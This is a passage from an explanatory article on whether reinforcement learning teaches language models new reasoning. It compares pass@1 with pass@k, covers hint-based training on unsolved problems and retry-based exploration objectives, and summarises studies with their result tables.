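pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has only two problems, and training makes the model much better at one but causes it to lose the other.

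| | Success rate, problem A | Success rate, problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

The reward curve would show only the rise from 16 to 40 percent.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues found this pattern in maths, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the base models, which had not yet undergone reinforcement learning, did better with tens or hundreds. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 fell. On the Minerva maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

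As with the exploitation gap, luck could explain some of the successes, since a model can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. To check this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest school maths problems that the models had solved. The base model had solved 25 of these, and its reasoning was correct at least once for 24 of them. The coding results support the same conclusion, since a model can almost never pass a full set of program tests by guessing.

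The researchers also tested whether lost entropy explained why the trained model's pass@k was lower than the base model's. They raised the trained model's sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, until its entropy matched the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so training had changed more than the amount of randomness.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* looked at 29 school maths problems that a small model got wrong before training, when it always chose the most likely token, but got right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 randomly sampled attempts at each.

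*Select and Improve* (2026) compared models that had been trained on only forward reasoning, only backward reasoning, or a mixture before reinforcement learning. In models trained on one strategy, reinforcement learning improved performance on problems suited to that strategy and barely affected the other type, and accuracy levelled off at about 60 percent (forward) or 50 percent (backward). Models trained on both did better because they could learn which strategy to use. In this experiment, the height of the plateau depended on what the model had learned before reinforcement learning.

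### Can longer or more selective training find new solutions?

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) challenges the view that reinforcement learning only amplifies what the base model can already do. It reports that models trained for much longer found strategies that the base model didn't reach even with extensive sampling.

NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that those gains slowed after thousands of steps, and that performance stagnated or got worse. The team then increased the number of attempts per problem, which NVIDIA says raised accuracy and shortened the answers. The first plateau therefore wasn't the limit of what the model could learn.

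Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, explain how a model can gain new solutions while its overall pass@256 falls. If one of eight attempts at a problem succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, so pass@256 on that problem is already practically 100 percent. More training on the problem can't raise its pass@256, but it can make the model's answers to other problems less varied.

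Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 7,500 maths problems for 20 epochs, or passes through the data. Between epochs 5 and 20, its average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent. The pass@1 scores alone would not have revealed this decline.

The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it failed on a larger number that the base model had solved. A few of the apparent gains may be chance, because a model with a 0.2 percent success rate on a problem fails 256 times in a row about 60 percent of the time. In a second, more convincing experiment, Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult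 benchmarks.

The fall in pass@256 that Yue and colleagues found is real, but it doesn't prove that a model has learned nothing new. These studies also don't establish a limit for the strongest current models, since they used much smaller ones.

### When every attempt fails

A model can't learn from rare successes if it never succeeds. Qu and colleagues studied this case using problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed in all 128 attempts.

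In separate experiments, an entropy bonus and a looser upper limit on updates, both meant to add randomness, made entropy grow sharply. But the share of problems the model could solve at least once in eight attempts stayed about the same as with ordinary training.

Small random errors can ruin a long solution, as in the corridor where one mistake is fatal. Suppose a solution takes 5,000 tokens, and extra randomness adds a 0.1 percent chance of an error at each token. If the model can't correct its errors, only about 0.7 percent of otherwise correct solutions would remain correct. Real models can often fix their mistakes, but adding randomness to token choices is still unlikely to produce an idea the model is missing.

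Mixing in easier problems didn't help either, because of the interference described earlier. Giving the model hints did help. Qu and colleagues gave it the beginning of a human-written solution and asked it to continue. Each hint was just long enough for at least one attempt to succeed, where possible. Half of the training on hard problems used these hints. The table shows success rates without hints, in percent. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition.

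| Training problems | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 |
| 256 hard | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.2 | 23.8 | 57.2 |
| 256 hard, 1,000 easy | 2.2 | 25.1 | 61.9 |
| 256 hard with hints | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 |
| 256 hard with hints, 1,000 easy | 14.0 | 36.4 | 62.0 |

Adding 1,000 easy problems raised the AIME score by 12 points but eliminated nearly all the one-attempt gains on the hard problems. Some of that loss may be due to less training on hard problems, which then made up only a fifth of the training set. With hints, however, the model did well on both AIME and the hard problems.

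A long run of failures doesn't prove that a problem is out of reach. The base model had failed each of these problems 128 times, yet it solved some of them within 16 attempts in the later test, scoring 7.4 percent.

The hints resemble the restarts that got the Atari agent past its plateau, because both put the learner where success is more likely. Here, the same network also had to learn to solve the problem from the beginning. Qu and colleagues think it managed this because it often restated the hint's early steps in its own words. When they told it not to repeat any of the hint, it did better with hints and worse without them.

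### Rewarding the best of several tries

Another approach is to change the objective to encourage exploration. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying* (Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) scores a policy by the best result it would get in several tries instead of by its average result.

In one of their examples, exactly one of two slot machines pays 1 point. There is a 75 percent chance that it is the first machine and a 25 percent chance that it is the second. With one try, the best policy is always to choose the first. With two tries scored by the better result, choosing the first machine with probability q is worth

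0.75 · (1 − (1 − q)²) + 0.25 · (1 − q²)

This peaks at 0.81, when q is 0.75. Always choosing the first machine gives only 0.75, because a second try on the same machine adds nothing. With three tries, the best q falls to 0.63.

Once the agent knows which machine pays, the best policy is again to choose it every time. Exploration therefore fades as the agent's uncertainty does, without a schedule or a bonus. Nishimori and colleagues built this objective into PPO. In the MinAtar games it scored higher than PPO with an entropy bonus, and in Craftax it was competitive with a carefully tuned version. They didn't test language models. Their exact calculation also needs a short list of actions that the agent can rank by value, whereas a language model chooses from a huge number of possible answers.

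Language-model researchers have tried a related idea, which is to train for pass@k directly. The value of a small increase in a problem's success rate is then

k · (1 − p)^(k − 1)

With a k of 16, this weight is about 14 when the model's success rate p is 1 percent but only 0.0005 when p is 50 percent, so training concentrates on problems the model rarely solves. On the hard problems that Qu and colleagues studied, however, this weighting made results worse, especially at larger values of k. If the model never solves a problem, there is no success to weight. When it succeeds occasionally, the method shrinks the difference in reward between right and wrong attempts, which slows learning.

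Chen and colleagues use the same formula only to decide how much to train on each problem, estimating p from eight attempts. With a k of 16, a problem with no successes gets a weight of 6 and one with a single success gets about 2, while training skips problems the model solved four or more times. When all eight attempts fail, training makes those wrong answers less likely, so the model can learn even without a correct answer.

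| Benchmark | Base model, pass@256 | Standard training, pass@256 | Weighted training, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2 | 92.0 | 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5 | 68.7 | 78.5 |
| MinervaMath | 80.9 | 72.4 | 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 63.3 |

Weighted training also raised pass@1 above the base model's on all four benchmarks, though usually by less than the best alternative did. On the first three, it kept the base model's range of solvable problems but hardly extended it. The 10-point gain on AIME amounts to only three more problems solved, because the competition has 30.
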